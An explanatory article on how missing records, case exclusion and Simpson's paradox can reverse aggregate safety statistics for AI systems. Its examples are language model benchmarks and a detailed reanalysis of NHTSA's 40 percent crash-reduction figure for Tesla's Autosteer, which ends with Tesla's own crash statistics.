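# How missing data and case exclusion can reverse aggregate AI safety statistics

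## How a total can point the wrong way

An aggregate statistic is a single figure that summarizes many records. Companies, regulators and researchers publish these figures about the safety of automated systems, such as a car fleet's crashes per million miles or the percentage of tests in which a language model misbehaved. The figures are often used to make comparisons, as in the claim that Tesla's Autosteer, a feature that steers a car within its lane, cut crashes by 40 percent. A comparison like this depends on which records exist, which of them the analyst excluded, and how the analyst combined the rest. A change in any of these can alter the size of the difference or reverse it, so that the system that looked safer now looks more dangerous. Statisticians have long known how such reversals happen, and most can be explained with arithmetic alone.

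### Rates and exposure

A rate is a number of events divided by exposure, the amount of use during which the events could have happened. Exposure is usually miles driven for a car and the number of tests run for a language model. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in 10 million miles, or one per million. If the records of 4 million miles disappear but all the crash reports remain, the calculated rate rises to 10 divided by 6, or about 1.67 per million. If four crash reports disappear instead and all the mileage records remain, the calculated rate falls to 0.6 per million, although the fleet's actual crash rate is one per million in both cases.

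Missing mileage distorts a comparison most when it is missing from only one side. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in 10 million miles in each of two periods, before and after a software update that changed nothing. If 4 million miles are missing from the earlier period only, the crash rate seems to drop from 1.67 to 1.0 per million miles, a 40 percent reduction caused entirely by the missing mileage. If both periods had lost the same share of their miles, both rates would be too high, but the percentage change between them would still be right.

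### Simpson's paradox

A total can mislead even when every record is present. In this invented example, an old and a new AI assistant each handle 1,000 requests, some ordinary and some risky:

| Failures | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Risky requests | 20 of 100 (20%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| All requests | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 79 of 1,000 (7.9%) |

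The new assistant does better on both ordinary and risky requests, yet the bottom row shows it failing almost three times as often overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the phenomenon as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. Statisticians call each subpopulation a stratum (plural strata). Karl Pearson and George Yule described the effect around 1900, and the name comes from a short paper Simpson published in 1951.

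This happens because a system's overall rate is an average of its rates in the strata, weighted by its own mix of work. The old assistant's overall rate is 0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and the new one's is 0.5 × 0.8% + 0.5 × 15% = 7.9%. Risky requests are hard for both assistants, and the new one got five times as many of them.

The same reversal occurs in real data. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) recounts a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. One succeeded in 83 percent of cases and the other in 78 percent. But the treatment with the lower overall rate did better on both small stones (93 against 87 percent) and large ones (73 against 69 percent). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Italy had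 a higher death rate among known cases than China in early Covid-19 data, although China's rate was higher within every age group.

A reversal requires two conditions. First, the two systems must face different mixes of ordinary and risky work. If the proportions are the same, an advantage in every stratum carries over to the total. Second, the ranges of the stratum rates must overlap. If the new assistant's worst rate were lower than the old one's best, no mix could put it behind. Simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites suggest that full reversals are rare, with a probability below about 3 percent in tables drawn at random. That is only mildly reassuring, because people choose particular roads, patients or tasks for trying new systems, and the resulting mix can easily be lopsided.

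Standardisation is the usual repair. It recomputes the rates as if both systems had faced the same mix. With the old assistant's mix, 90 percent ordinary and 10 percent risky, the new assistant's rate is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.2 percent, against 2.9 percent for the old one. The choice of mix is open, and it changes the result:

| Mix of requests | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
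| The old assistant's (90% ordinary, 10% risky) | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Both assistants' requests together (70%, 30%) | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| The new assistant's (50%, 50%) | 10.5% | 7.9% |

The new assistant wins in every row because it wins in both strata, and only the gap changes, from 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points. But when each system is better in one stratum, the winner depends on the mix. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study of how the composition of a test affects language model scores, found that 29.5 percent of model pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. For those pairs, changing the proportions of the two subjects can change which model ranks higher overall.

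### When to trust the total

Either the strata or the total can give the right answer, depending on how the strata came about. The table alone cannot show which to use.

Suppose users choose which assistant to open and send their risky requests to the new one, having heard that it copes better. The kind of request then influences both which system gets the work and whether the work fails. Such a common cause is a confounder, and the analyst should adjust for it by comparing within strata or by standardising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the rule in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it, the back-door criterion. One may adjust for a set of variables Z if the system under study influences none of them, and if holding them fixed blocks every path by which some outside factor could link the choice of system with the outcome. The effect of the system is then

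P(failure | do(system)) = Σ P(failure | system, Z) × P(Z),

where "do" means that someone imposes the system instead of merely observing who uses it, and the sum runs over the values of Z. This is standardisation with the mix of the whole population as its weights. For the two assistants it gives the middle row of the table above, 6.7 against 5.1 percent.

With the same numbers but different strata, the total can be the right comparison. Suppose the strata are sessions in which the assistant only wrote text and sessions in which it began editing the user's files, and the assistant itself determines which kind each session becomes. The old assistant edits files in a tenth of its sessions and the new one in half. File editing is then a mediator, a step on the path from system to failure. A user who switches will get the 7.9 percent failure rate, and standardising to the old mix would hide the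 increase in file editing that causes the extra failures.

Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, describe a textbook example in which a drug seems to lower survival overall but raises it among men and among women, so the analyst should split the data by gender. If the same figures instead described patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, the combined data would give the right answer, because the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. No statistical method can tell the two cases apart, so the analyst needs knowledge from outside the data set to decide whether to split the data.

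American college admission tests are a real case in which the total was the better guide. Average verbal scores rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002 but fell among students in every grade band from A+ to C. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best students in each band moved up to the next one, which lowered the average of the band they left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would be a mistake to conclude from the bands that students were getting worse.

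It can still make sense to hold a mediator fixed when the question is about one path rather than the overall effect. In the 1970s, men had a higher overall admission rate than women to graduate programmes at Berkeley, but researchers could not find a bias towards men in any individual department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Gender may well have influenced the choice of department, which would make department a mediator, but someone who wants to know whether the departments discriminated still has good reason to compare within them. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know how safely the assistant edits files, once it is doing so, needs the stratum, even though a company deciding whether to switch needs the total.

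Splitting the data by every available variable does not solve the problem either. Dai and Wang prove that for any number of factors there is a set of probabilities in which the conclusion flips each time the analyst adds another. In their worked example, one treatment leads by 80 to 60 percent overall, trails within every stratum of a first factor, leads again within every stratum when a second is added, and trails again with a third. The construction is artificial, but it shows why a publisher who adjusts for five factors instead of two has not necessarily come closer to the truth, and why the reasons for each adjustment matter more than the number of adjustments.

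### Why records go missing

Every language model in a test usually gets the same questions, which protects the comparison from Simpson's paradox because each model's total covers the same mix of easy and hard questions. But answers can go missing when a server fails, a model refuses, or the scoring program can't read an output. If one model loses its hard questions and another doesn't, their mixes differ and the paradox is possible again.

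The amount of harm depends on why the records are missing. Statisticians use Donald Rubin's classification, which has three categories with confusingly similar names.

Data are missing *completely at random* when their absence is unrelated to the results or to anything else that bears on them. The exclusions in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, come close to this. Under its rules, quota errors, server errors and timeouts are invalid measurements, which the testers exclude and repeat, but a malformed file from a completed call counts as a failure. When a provider rejected four calls to the model Sarvam-105B without producing any output, the testers ran them again. Server outages are unrelated to how hard the physics is, but timeouts are less clear-cut, since a model that takes longer on hard tasks will time out on them more often.

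Data are missing *at random* when their absence may depend on recorded information but, among cases where that information is the same, does not depend on the missing value itself. Many readers wrongly take the term to mean pure chance. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, found that GPT-4o declined 0.44 percent of open-ended questions overall, but 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2 percent in Zulu. With 400 responses per language, those two languages account for about 14 of its 16 refusals. Suppose an evaluator dropped the refusals, and that within each language they were unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. The pooled score would then give Swahili and Zulu slightly too little weight. Scoring each language separately and restoring the original proportions, which is standardisation again, would correct this.

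Data are missing *not at random* when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by deleting every wrong answer to some test questions, to imitate questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a plain score of 60 percent. If half of its 40 wrong answers are deleted, it scores 60 of 80, or 75 percent. A larger test would not help, because wrong answers to the extra questions would be deleted in the same way.

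Assigning a real case to one of these categories takes judgement. Qu and colleagues list safety refusals among the causes of data missing completely at random, then use safety mechanisms to motivate the opposite assumption. Either assumption could hold. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* (Gorbach, Morris and Carpenter, 2026) explains that deciding between them would require comparing the observed values with the missing ones, which nobody has. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, 41 of 4,012 responses (about 1 percent) came back blank, and graders gave them zero. The logs show which responses were blank but not fully why. Of those blanks, 22 came from a single model, Ministral 3 14B Base, which had only 236 questions to answer, so the treatment of blanks affects 9 percent of its score.

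### Dropping the incomplete cases

The most common way to handle missing data is complete-case analysis, which uses only the records that have every value the analysis needs. According to Gorbach and colleagues, it is the default in most statistical software, so an analyst can use it without noticing. It does not bias a simple failure rate if the missing cases would have failed as often as the others.

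Missing data can distort two failure rates while barely changing how they compare. Suppose system A fails 100 of 1,000 tests and system B fails 50 of 1,000, but half of each system's failures are missing from the data. The rates drop from 10 and 5 percent to 5.3 and 2.6 percent. Both are far too low, but A still looks about twice as bad, and the ratio of their odds of failure stays at 2.1. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* gives the general rule for logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes: the comparison stays unbiased if missingness depends only on the outcome, but generally becomes biased if it depends on both the outcome and the variable being compared, which here is the system. If A is missing 60 failures and B is missing none, A's rate falls to 4.3 percent (40 of 940) while B's stays at 5 percent, so A wrongly appears safer than B.

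Evaluators of language models have tried several ways around this. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every refusal, unreadable output and missing item as wrong, so the denominator stays fixed and a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. This rule makes sense for a licensing exam, but in a safety test it could penalize a model for refusing to help with something dangerous, which may be what the developer wanted. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in language models, excludes refusals but also repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most frequent answer to the same item. Combined with other choices, such as whether to keep a duplicate item, this yields 48 versions of the analysis. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on how refusals are handled, although filling the gaps this way assumes that the missing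 answers would have resembled the usual ones.

### Worst-case bounds

Analysts can also bound the true failure rate without guessing how the missing cases turned out. The true rate equals the failure rate among recorded cases times their share of all cases, plus the failure rate among missing cases times their share. The rate among missing cases is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 100 percent. Substituting those two extremes gives worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values the true rate could have. The gap between the bounds equals the share of cases that are missing.

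Suppose two systems each undergo 1,000 tests. System A has 900 recorded results with 45 failures, and system B has 950 with 76. A complete-case analysis, which uses only the recorded results, gives failure rates of 5 percent for A and 8 percent for B, so A looks better by 3 points. A's true rate is 4.5 percent if none of its 100 missing tests failed and 14.5 percent if all of them did. For B, the limits are 7.6 and 12.6 percent. B's rate minus A's could therefore be anywhere from −6.9 to +8.1 points, so the records alone do not establish which system is safer. If each system were missing only 10 results, with 50 recorded failures for A and 80 for B, the difference would be between 2 and 4 points, and A would have the lower failure rate regardless of the missing results.

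*Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Higgins, White and Wood, 2008) combines 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. Among patients with known outcomes, those on the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on placebo. Filling in the missing outcomes in the drug's favour raised the ratio to 2.42, and filling them in against the drug lowered it to 0.94, which would make the drug slightly worse than placebo. Most of that spread came from two trials that reported outcomes for only 59 and 50 percent of their patients.

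Statisticians disagree about how useful such bounds are. William Cochran, who helped to propose a version of the idea for surveys in the 1950s, later judged the results too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar complaint about bounds on treatment effects, which often include zero. The economist Charles Manski, who revived the approach, instead criticises researchers who settle on one of several hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). A prominent example is assuming that data are missing at random, which is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, inferences become less credible as their assumptions get stronger, so a precise figure that rests on a doubtful assumption is less informative than it appears.

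The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody thinks it likely that every missing patient on haloperidol got worse while every missing patient on placebo recovered, and the benefit held up under nearly all the milder assumptions that Higgins and colleagues tried. The bounds work best as a first check. If a comparison keeps its direction at both bounds, there is no need to argue about the missing cases. If it doesn't, whoever published the figure should give readers a reason to believe that the missing cases resemble the rest. Higgins and colleagues recommend using the recorded reasons for absence, so that a patient who left a trial because the drug wasn't working counts differently from one who moved away. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which tests language models that grade other models' output, keeps the information needed for this step by logging refusals flagged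 by the provider separately from answers that its software could not read.

### Selection effects

Worst-case bounds need a count of the missing cases, which is often unavailable. A selection effect arises when the thing under study also influences which cases enter the data. Suppose an old chatbot and a new one each have 1,000 conversations, of which 20, or 2 percent, are harmful. Staff review all of the new chatbot's conversations because it is new, but only the 100 of the old one's that drew a complaint, including all 20 harmful ones. The review file then shows harm in 2 percent of the new chatbot's conversations and 20 percent of the old one's. Every row in the file is complete, so a check for blank cells would find nothing wrong.

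Analysts can also create this distortion by excluding cases. Pearce and Lawlor give the example of research on whether obesity causes pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Many studies of pregnancy leave out women who gave birth early. But obese women tend to have shorter pregnancies, and doctors often end a pregnancy early because of pre-eclampsia. The exclusion therefore depends on both obesity and pre-eclampsia, and it can make a real link between them look weaker than it is. If researchers keep the excluded women's records, anyone can add them back and see how much the result changes. The 900 chatbot conversations that nobody reviewed can be counted only if someone kept a log of all use.

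## The 40 percent crash reduction credited to Tesla's Autosteer

In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40 percent after the company installed Autosteer. The statistics company Quality Control Systems Corp. reanalyzed the same records in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) and found a 59 percent rise among the cars with complete mileage records. It traced NHTSA's result to missing mileage. For most of the 43,781 cars, NHTSA did not know the mileage at which Autosteer was installed, and it left out miles it could not assign to the period before or after installation while still counting the crashes.

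### The announcement

The figure was a by-product of a defect investigation. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's package of driver assistance features, hit a tractor trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in June and closed it on January 19, 2017, without finding a defect. The closing document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), deals mostly with automatic braking, warnings to drivers and how drivers misuse the system. Only one short paragraph, near the end, covers crash rates. The investigators compared airbag deployments per mile before and after Autosteer was installed, for all 2014 to 2016 Model S and 2016 Model X cars with the Autopilot package, and wrote that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation."

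The agency published a chart of the crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, about 1.3 and 0.8 per million miles, but not the number of crashes or miles used to calculate them. According to one footnote, only about a third of the cars had been driven at all before installation. According to another, the rates covered all miles and were "not limited to actual Autopilot use," so the "after" miles include driving with Autosteer switched off. Even a flawless calculation would have measured how often cars with Autosteer installed crash, which may differ from how often they crash while Autosteer is steering.

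The 40 percent figure soon circulated without these qualifications. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the report's sentence about it on the day the report came out. In March 2018 another driver died in a Model X on Autopilot. CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018) reprinted Tesla's response, in which the company wrote that the US government had found the first version of Autopilot "to reduce crash rates by as much as 40%." Tesla was now attributing to the software a difference that NHTSA had found by comparing two periods.

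The agency objected that May. As Insurance Journal (2018) reported, NHTSA called its work a "cursory comparison" that had not looked at whether Autosteer was engaged and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology." It had only wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, since that could have been a reason to investigate further. This statement rejected Tesla's reading of the number but left the number itself standing. (The technology site Hackaday later wrote that NHTSA had retracted the claim, which goes further than the agency's own words.)

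### How the data came out

Until late 2018, outsiders could only guess how the 40 percent figure was calculated. Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who studies automated driving, attempted "some crude reverse engineering" in an April post for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018). By then, Randy Whitfield, the president of Quality Control Systems, had been trying for more than a year to get the underlying records.

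On February 24, 2017, Whitfield's company asked NHTSA for the mileage and airbag data under the Freedom of Information Act, along with any formulas, weights or adjustments. NHTSA promised a response by April 14 but missed that deadline. On June 28, the company sued the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA. The company did not learn until July 21 that the agency had denied the request, saying that releasing the data was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm."

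*New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* describes the court case. It is a sharply worded account by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy whose president often works with Whitfield. NHTSA also argued that the data would expose its internal deliberations. On September 30, 2018, Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to rule outright for either side but found neither of the agency's arguments persuasive. She wrote that the investigator seemed to have done "a straightforward mathematical calculation," dividing airbag deployments by miles. NHTSA then dropped its objection and released the spreadsheet on November 27, 2018, before any final judgment and 641 days after the request.

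This outcome was normal for the agency. Wolfe (2019), in *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits*, counted 12 lawsuits seeking NHTSA records since 2007. The agency had to hand over documents in all nine that had ended.

The lawsuit also revealed a detail that mattered more than the totals. NHTSA had asked Tesla for the mileage at which each car received Autosteer, but Tesla instead gave the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it. It is unclear whether Tesla explained the substitution, because the public copy of its answer has redactions. If the two readings are the same, they give the mileage at installation. Otherwise, the installation happened at an unknown mileage between them.

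### Where the miles went

NHTSA's division was correct. Its spreadsheet has 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million. The second rate is 39 percent lower. Chance alone is a poor explanation for such a gap: if the crash counts vary as random events usually do, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 21 to 52 percent. (A second worksheet in the same file has 84 and 189 deployments and slightly fewer miles, which makes the fall 38 percent. Quality Control Systems Corp. found no explanation for the difference.)

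The trouble is in the mileage. Whitfield sorted the cars by which odometer readings they had:

| Odometer readings | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Readings before and after, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
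| A reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

Only the first group has complete figures for both kinds of mileage. For the 14,791 cars in the second, NHTSA seems to have assumed that Autosteer was in the car from the day of sale, so that every mile belonged to the "after" period. This is reasonable for most of them but can't be right for all, because three had a crash that the file dates to before installation.

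For the third group, NHTSA left some miles out of its count. Suppose a car's last reading before Autosteer was at 3,000 miles and its next reading was at 9,000. NHTSA counted the first 3,000 miles as "before", started counting "after" miles at 9,000, and left out the 6,000 in between. A crash during those 6,000 miles would still have been included in one of the two crash totals. For the 8,881 cars together, the gap is about 2.6 times as large as all the "before" miles NHTSA counted. Leaving it out made both crash rates too high, but it inflated the "before" rate more because that rate had the smaller denominator.

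The last large group, 14,260 cars or nearly a third of the fleet, had a mileage reading some time after installation but none before. NHTSA counted the 78.4 million miles these cars drove from that reading onwards. For the period before installation, it counted their 15 crashes but none of their miles. A crash rate can't be calculated without miles, so these crashes affected the result only because NHTSA added them to the crashes of other cars and divided the total by the other cars' miles.

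Including the three from the second group, 18 of the 86 "before" crashes had no matching mileage. Removing those 18 and leaving the rest of NHTSA's calculation unchanged shrinks the fall in the crash rate from 39 to 22 percent. It is fairer to apply the same test to both periods and keep only the first and third groups, whose cars have some recorded miles both before and after Autosteer. These cars had 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before Autosteer and 109 in 116.1 million after, a fall of 11 percent in the crash rate, so most of the announced reduction came from cars that could not be compared with their own past. The confidence interval runs from a 34 percent fall to a 21 percent rise, and the calculation still does not account for the gap in the third group.

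NHTSA's first footnote contains the same error. The agency counted "before" miles for 14,639 cars, the third of the fleet that the footnote mentions. But mileage readings show that 28,904 cars, about two thirds of the fleet, had been driven before they got Autosteer. The agency had treated cars with no record of earlier driving as if they had not been driven before Autosteer was installed. Whitfield pointed out that the reduction would have looked even larger if more of the installation mileage had been missing.

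### The cars with complete records

Complete-case analysis avoids this problem by using only the 5,714 cars in the first group. Before Autosteer, these cars had 32 crashes in 42.0 million miles, or 0.76 per million miles. After Autosteer, they had 64 crashes in 52.8 million miles, or 1.21 per million. Crashes doubled while mileage grew by 26 percent, so the crash rate rose by 59 percent.

Quality Control Systems Corp. gives no confidence interval for that rise, but the counts are enough to work one out. If crashes are random events at a steady rate, the interval for the ratio of the two rates is

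1.59 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/32 + 1/64)),

which runs from 1.04 to 2.43. The true change could be anything from a 4 percent rise to a 143 percent rise. An interval that starts so close to 1 doesn't leave much room for mistakes in the data. If a single crash belonged in the "before" column instead of the "after" column, the lower end would fall just below 1, and the rise would no longer be statistically significant. The two worksheets in NHTSA's file already disagree by two crashes before Autosteer and three after.

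Whitfield also fitted a logistic regression, and its result looks much stronger. He split each car's history into one segment before Autosteer and one after, then estimated the odds that a segment contained an airbag deployment, given its mileage and whether the car had Autosteer. The estimated odds were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer (confidence interval 1.57 to 3.8).

This second figure deserves less trust than the simple ratio. The cars are the same in both periods and the crashes doubled, so the odds ratio is about 2.0 before adjusting for mileage. The cars drove further in the "after" period, so the adjustment should lower the ratio towards 1.6. Instead, the ratio rose to 2.4, because in the fitted model cars that drove more had fewer crashes. Whitfield noted that the mileage coefficient had the "wrong" sign and suggested that the data may not be accurate enough, or that a crash may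 reduce a car's mileage by keeping it off the road for repairs. If crashes do reduce mileage, adjusting for mileage distorts the comparison.

### Bounds for the missing miles

The data from the remaining cars can't establish a single answer, but they can limit it to a range. In the group of 8,881 cars, every mile in the gap was driven either before or after Autosteer was installed, so assigning all of those miles first to "before" and then to "after" gives the worst-case bounds.

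The bounds below are new calculations from Quality Control Systems Corp.'s totals, since the company did not compute such bounds itself. It described the gap as 2.6 times the group's "before" miles and about 8 percent less than its "after" miles, which puts the gap at 58 to 59 million miles. The table uses 58.5 million and leaves the crash counts unchanged. The last column shows how each choice affects NHTSA's figure for the whole fleet.

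| Where the gap miles go | Crashes per million miles before, 8,881 cars | Crashes per million miles after, 8,881 cars | Change, 8,881 cars | Change, all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as NHTSA did | 1.59 | 0.71 | −55% | −39% |
| All to "after" | 1.59 | 0.37 | −77% | −51% |
| Half to each | 0.69 | 0.49 | −30% | −21% |
| All to "before" | 0.44 | 0.71 | +60% | +17% |

It is unknown whether the crash rate rose or fell, both for these cars and for the fleet. The two extremes are unlikely, because the bottom row would require every car to have received Autosteer just before its next odometer reading, and the row for "after" would require every car to have received it just after the previous one. For the group of 8,881 cars, the crash rate rose if more than about 71 percent of the gap was driven before installation, and fell if less was.

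Whitfield believed that much of the gap mileage was driven without Autosteer. When he sorted the cars by their recorded "before" miles, he found that the gap was overwhelmingly concentrated among those with the fewest. A car whose last early reading was at 100 miles probably did most of its pre-Autosteer driving in the gap. But the pattern can't show when in the gap Autosteer was installed, and a car with few recorded "before" miles might have received it when nearly new. The even split therefore seems to favor Autosteer, but his finding doesn't rule it out.

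The even split also assumes that the 14,260 cars with no "before" miles really had none. Under that split, the reduction for the whole fleet disappears if these cars had driven an average of about 1,700 miles before they got Autosteer. The cars with exact records had driven about 7,400 miles by then. Nobody has shown that 1,700 is the right number, but it is an ordinary distance for a car, and the agency's conclusion depended on treating these cars' earlier mileage as zero.

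### Objections to the reanalysis

Tesla rejected the 59 percent figure at once. In a statement printed in Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds*, it objected that the analysis "dismissed the data from all but 5,714 vehicles" and covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. Tesla also repeated that NHTSA had found no defect, and cited its own later safety reports, which use different data.

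Tesla's point about total mileage is weak because it applies equally to the data behind the 40 percent reduction. Tesla said its cars had by then driven more than 10 billion miles, and NHTSA's full data set covered 301 million, at most about 3 percent of that total. If the data are too old and limited to support a rise in the crash rate, they also can't support the reduction Tesla had been citing a year earlier.

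The point about the 5,714 cars with complete records is much better. They are 13 percent of the fleet, and results from them apply to the other 87 percent only if the two groups are similar. Crash rates after installation suggest that they aren't. The cars with exact records crashed 1.21 times per million miles, while the other three large groups crashed 0.77, 0.71 and 0.59 times. The last two rates are, if anything, too high, because some of the "after" miles are missing. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Something set the 5,714 cars apart, perhaps how their owners drove or how Tesla's system recorded them, and it may also have affected the change in crash rate from before to after installation.

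The 14,791 cars that probably came with Autosteer had a crash rate of 0.77, almost the same as the rate of the 5,714 cars before they had it. If Autosteer made cars crash 59 percent more often, we would expect a higher rate among cars sold with it. A former government statistician made this observation in a Hackaday analysis, doubted that the difference had much to do with Autosteer, and suggested that early adopters might have driven less carefully or tried out the new feature recklessly. Combining the two groups' "after" records reduces the increase to 33 percent, or to 22 percent if the three stray "before" crashes also count. The confidence intervals for both figures include no change.

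A selection effect also biases the result towards a rise. The data cover only cars that eventually had the Autopilot package, so they would leave out a car destroyed in a crash before Autosteer came out but include one destroyed afterwards. Of the 86 cars with a "before" crash, 83 were later back on the road with Autosteer, which Whitfield called remarkable. It is less surprising if the file left out the cars that did not survive. The number of missing cars is unknown, but only about 19 more "before" crashes among cars like the 5,714 would make the two rates equal.

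Automatic emergency braking biases the comparison in the opposite direction, toward fewer crashes after Autosteer. Tesla introduced it, along with forward collision warning, before Autosteer, so all of the "after" miles had these features and only some of the "before" miles did. NHTSA's closing report cited an estimate that automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes by 40 percent, so better braking could have produced some of the reduction the agency credited to Autosteer. In *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, Niedermeyer (2019) recalled raising this objection in 2017. The new braking doesn't help explain the rise among the 5,714 cars, which might have been larger without it.

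Some crashes may also be missing. Whitfield wondered how Tesla could have known about nearly every airbag deployment, since a fast crash in a remote area might stop the car from sending data. If Tesla recorded a larger share of crashes in one period than in the other, both the fall and the rise would be wrong by an unknown amount. The file also lacks the mileage at which each crash happened. With those mileages, an analyst could have used survival analysis, which compares the crash risk at each mileage for all cars still on the road.

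Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, distrusted both Whitfield and his analysis. He described Quality Control Systems as a one-man operation, wrote that most of the data seemed to support NHTSA, and preferred the agency's judgement. Whitfield has worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, although he told Wolfe that no client had paid for the lawsuit, and his report declares no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors. None of this affects the calculations, which anyone can repeat from the published totals. Lambert was wrong that most of the data supported NHTSA, because the 29,051 cars in the second and fourth groups, two thirds of the total, have no recorded "before" miles and so can't be evidence for or against the agency's finding.

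Whitfield introduced the 59 percent increase with the words "if these data are to be believed" and wrote that his company could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. Niedermeyer considered the 40 percent claim "definitively debunked," but thought the small sample could hardly prove that Autosteer increased crashes. The records do not show whether it reduced or increased them, because the 40 percent fall depends on miles that NHTSA left out and the 59 percent rise depends on an unusual eighth of the fleet. Insurance records studied at the time by the Highway Loss Data Institute showed 13 percent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

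### NHTSA's explanation

The best defence of the original number is that NHTSA never meant people to rely on it heavily. The agency was looking for defects, and a quick comparison is a sensible way to decide whether to look further. Smith took this view when the reanalysis came out, telling Claims Journal that an overworked agency had made a rough estimate, which then "probably took on greater significance than anyone intended."

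However, the calculation was also badly suited to the purpose NHTSA gave for it in 2018, which was to catch a rise in crashes. Missing "before" miles make a rise harder to see. If half of those miles were missing and all the "after" miles were present, the calculation would show no change even if the true crash rate had doubled. NHTSA counted "before" miles for only about half of the cars that had driven any. Finding no increase, or even a sizeable fall, was therefore weak evidence that crashes had not risen.

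Quality Control Systems Corp. pointed out that NHTSA had asked Tesla only about cars with the Autopilot package. A better design would have used cars of the same models and years without the package as a control group. If their crash rate had changed by the same amount over the same months, Autosteer could not have been the reason.

In February 2019 NHTSA said it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest" and would comment "as appropriate." When Wolfe wrote about the lawsuit the following month, the agency did not answer questions. It still does not require manufacturers to report how far their cars have driven, as two senators complained in a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

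## Tesla's own comparisons of assisted and unassisted driving

Tesla cited NHTSA's Autosteer figure in March 2018 and began publishing its own crash statistics a few months later. These have always shown that its cars crash less often per mile with driver assistance switched on. For Autopilot, most of that advantage disappears after a correction for road type, and in some calendar quarters it reverses. The newer figures for Full Self-Driving still show an advantage after the same correction, but it could reflect differences in drivers or driving conditions that Tesla does not control for.

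### What Tesla counts

Tesla's first reports gave the average miles between crashes in each quarter for three kinds of driving: with Autopilot, without Autopilot but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and with neither. A crash counted if an airbag or another active restraint deployed. Tesla did not publish the number of crashes or miles used to calculate the averages. From the second quarter of 2021, it reported one group for driving without Autopilot instead of two.

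In November 2025 Tesla changed the reports again. The old reports combined Autopilot, which is meant for highways, with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets while the driver watches. The new report left out Autopilot and separated highways from other roads. It also separated major collisions, in which an airbag or similar one-use restraint deploys, from minor ones. Tesla tells buyers on its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the system "keeps you safer with 7x fewer major and minor collisions."

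An update in February 2026 included rounded counts for North America, which Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists:

| Type of driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Tesla, manual, with active safety features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
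| Tesla, manual, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

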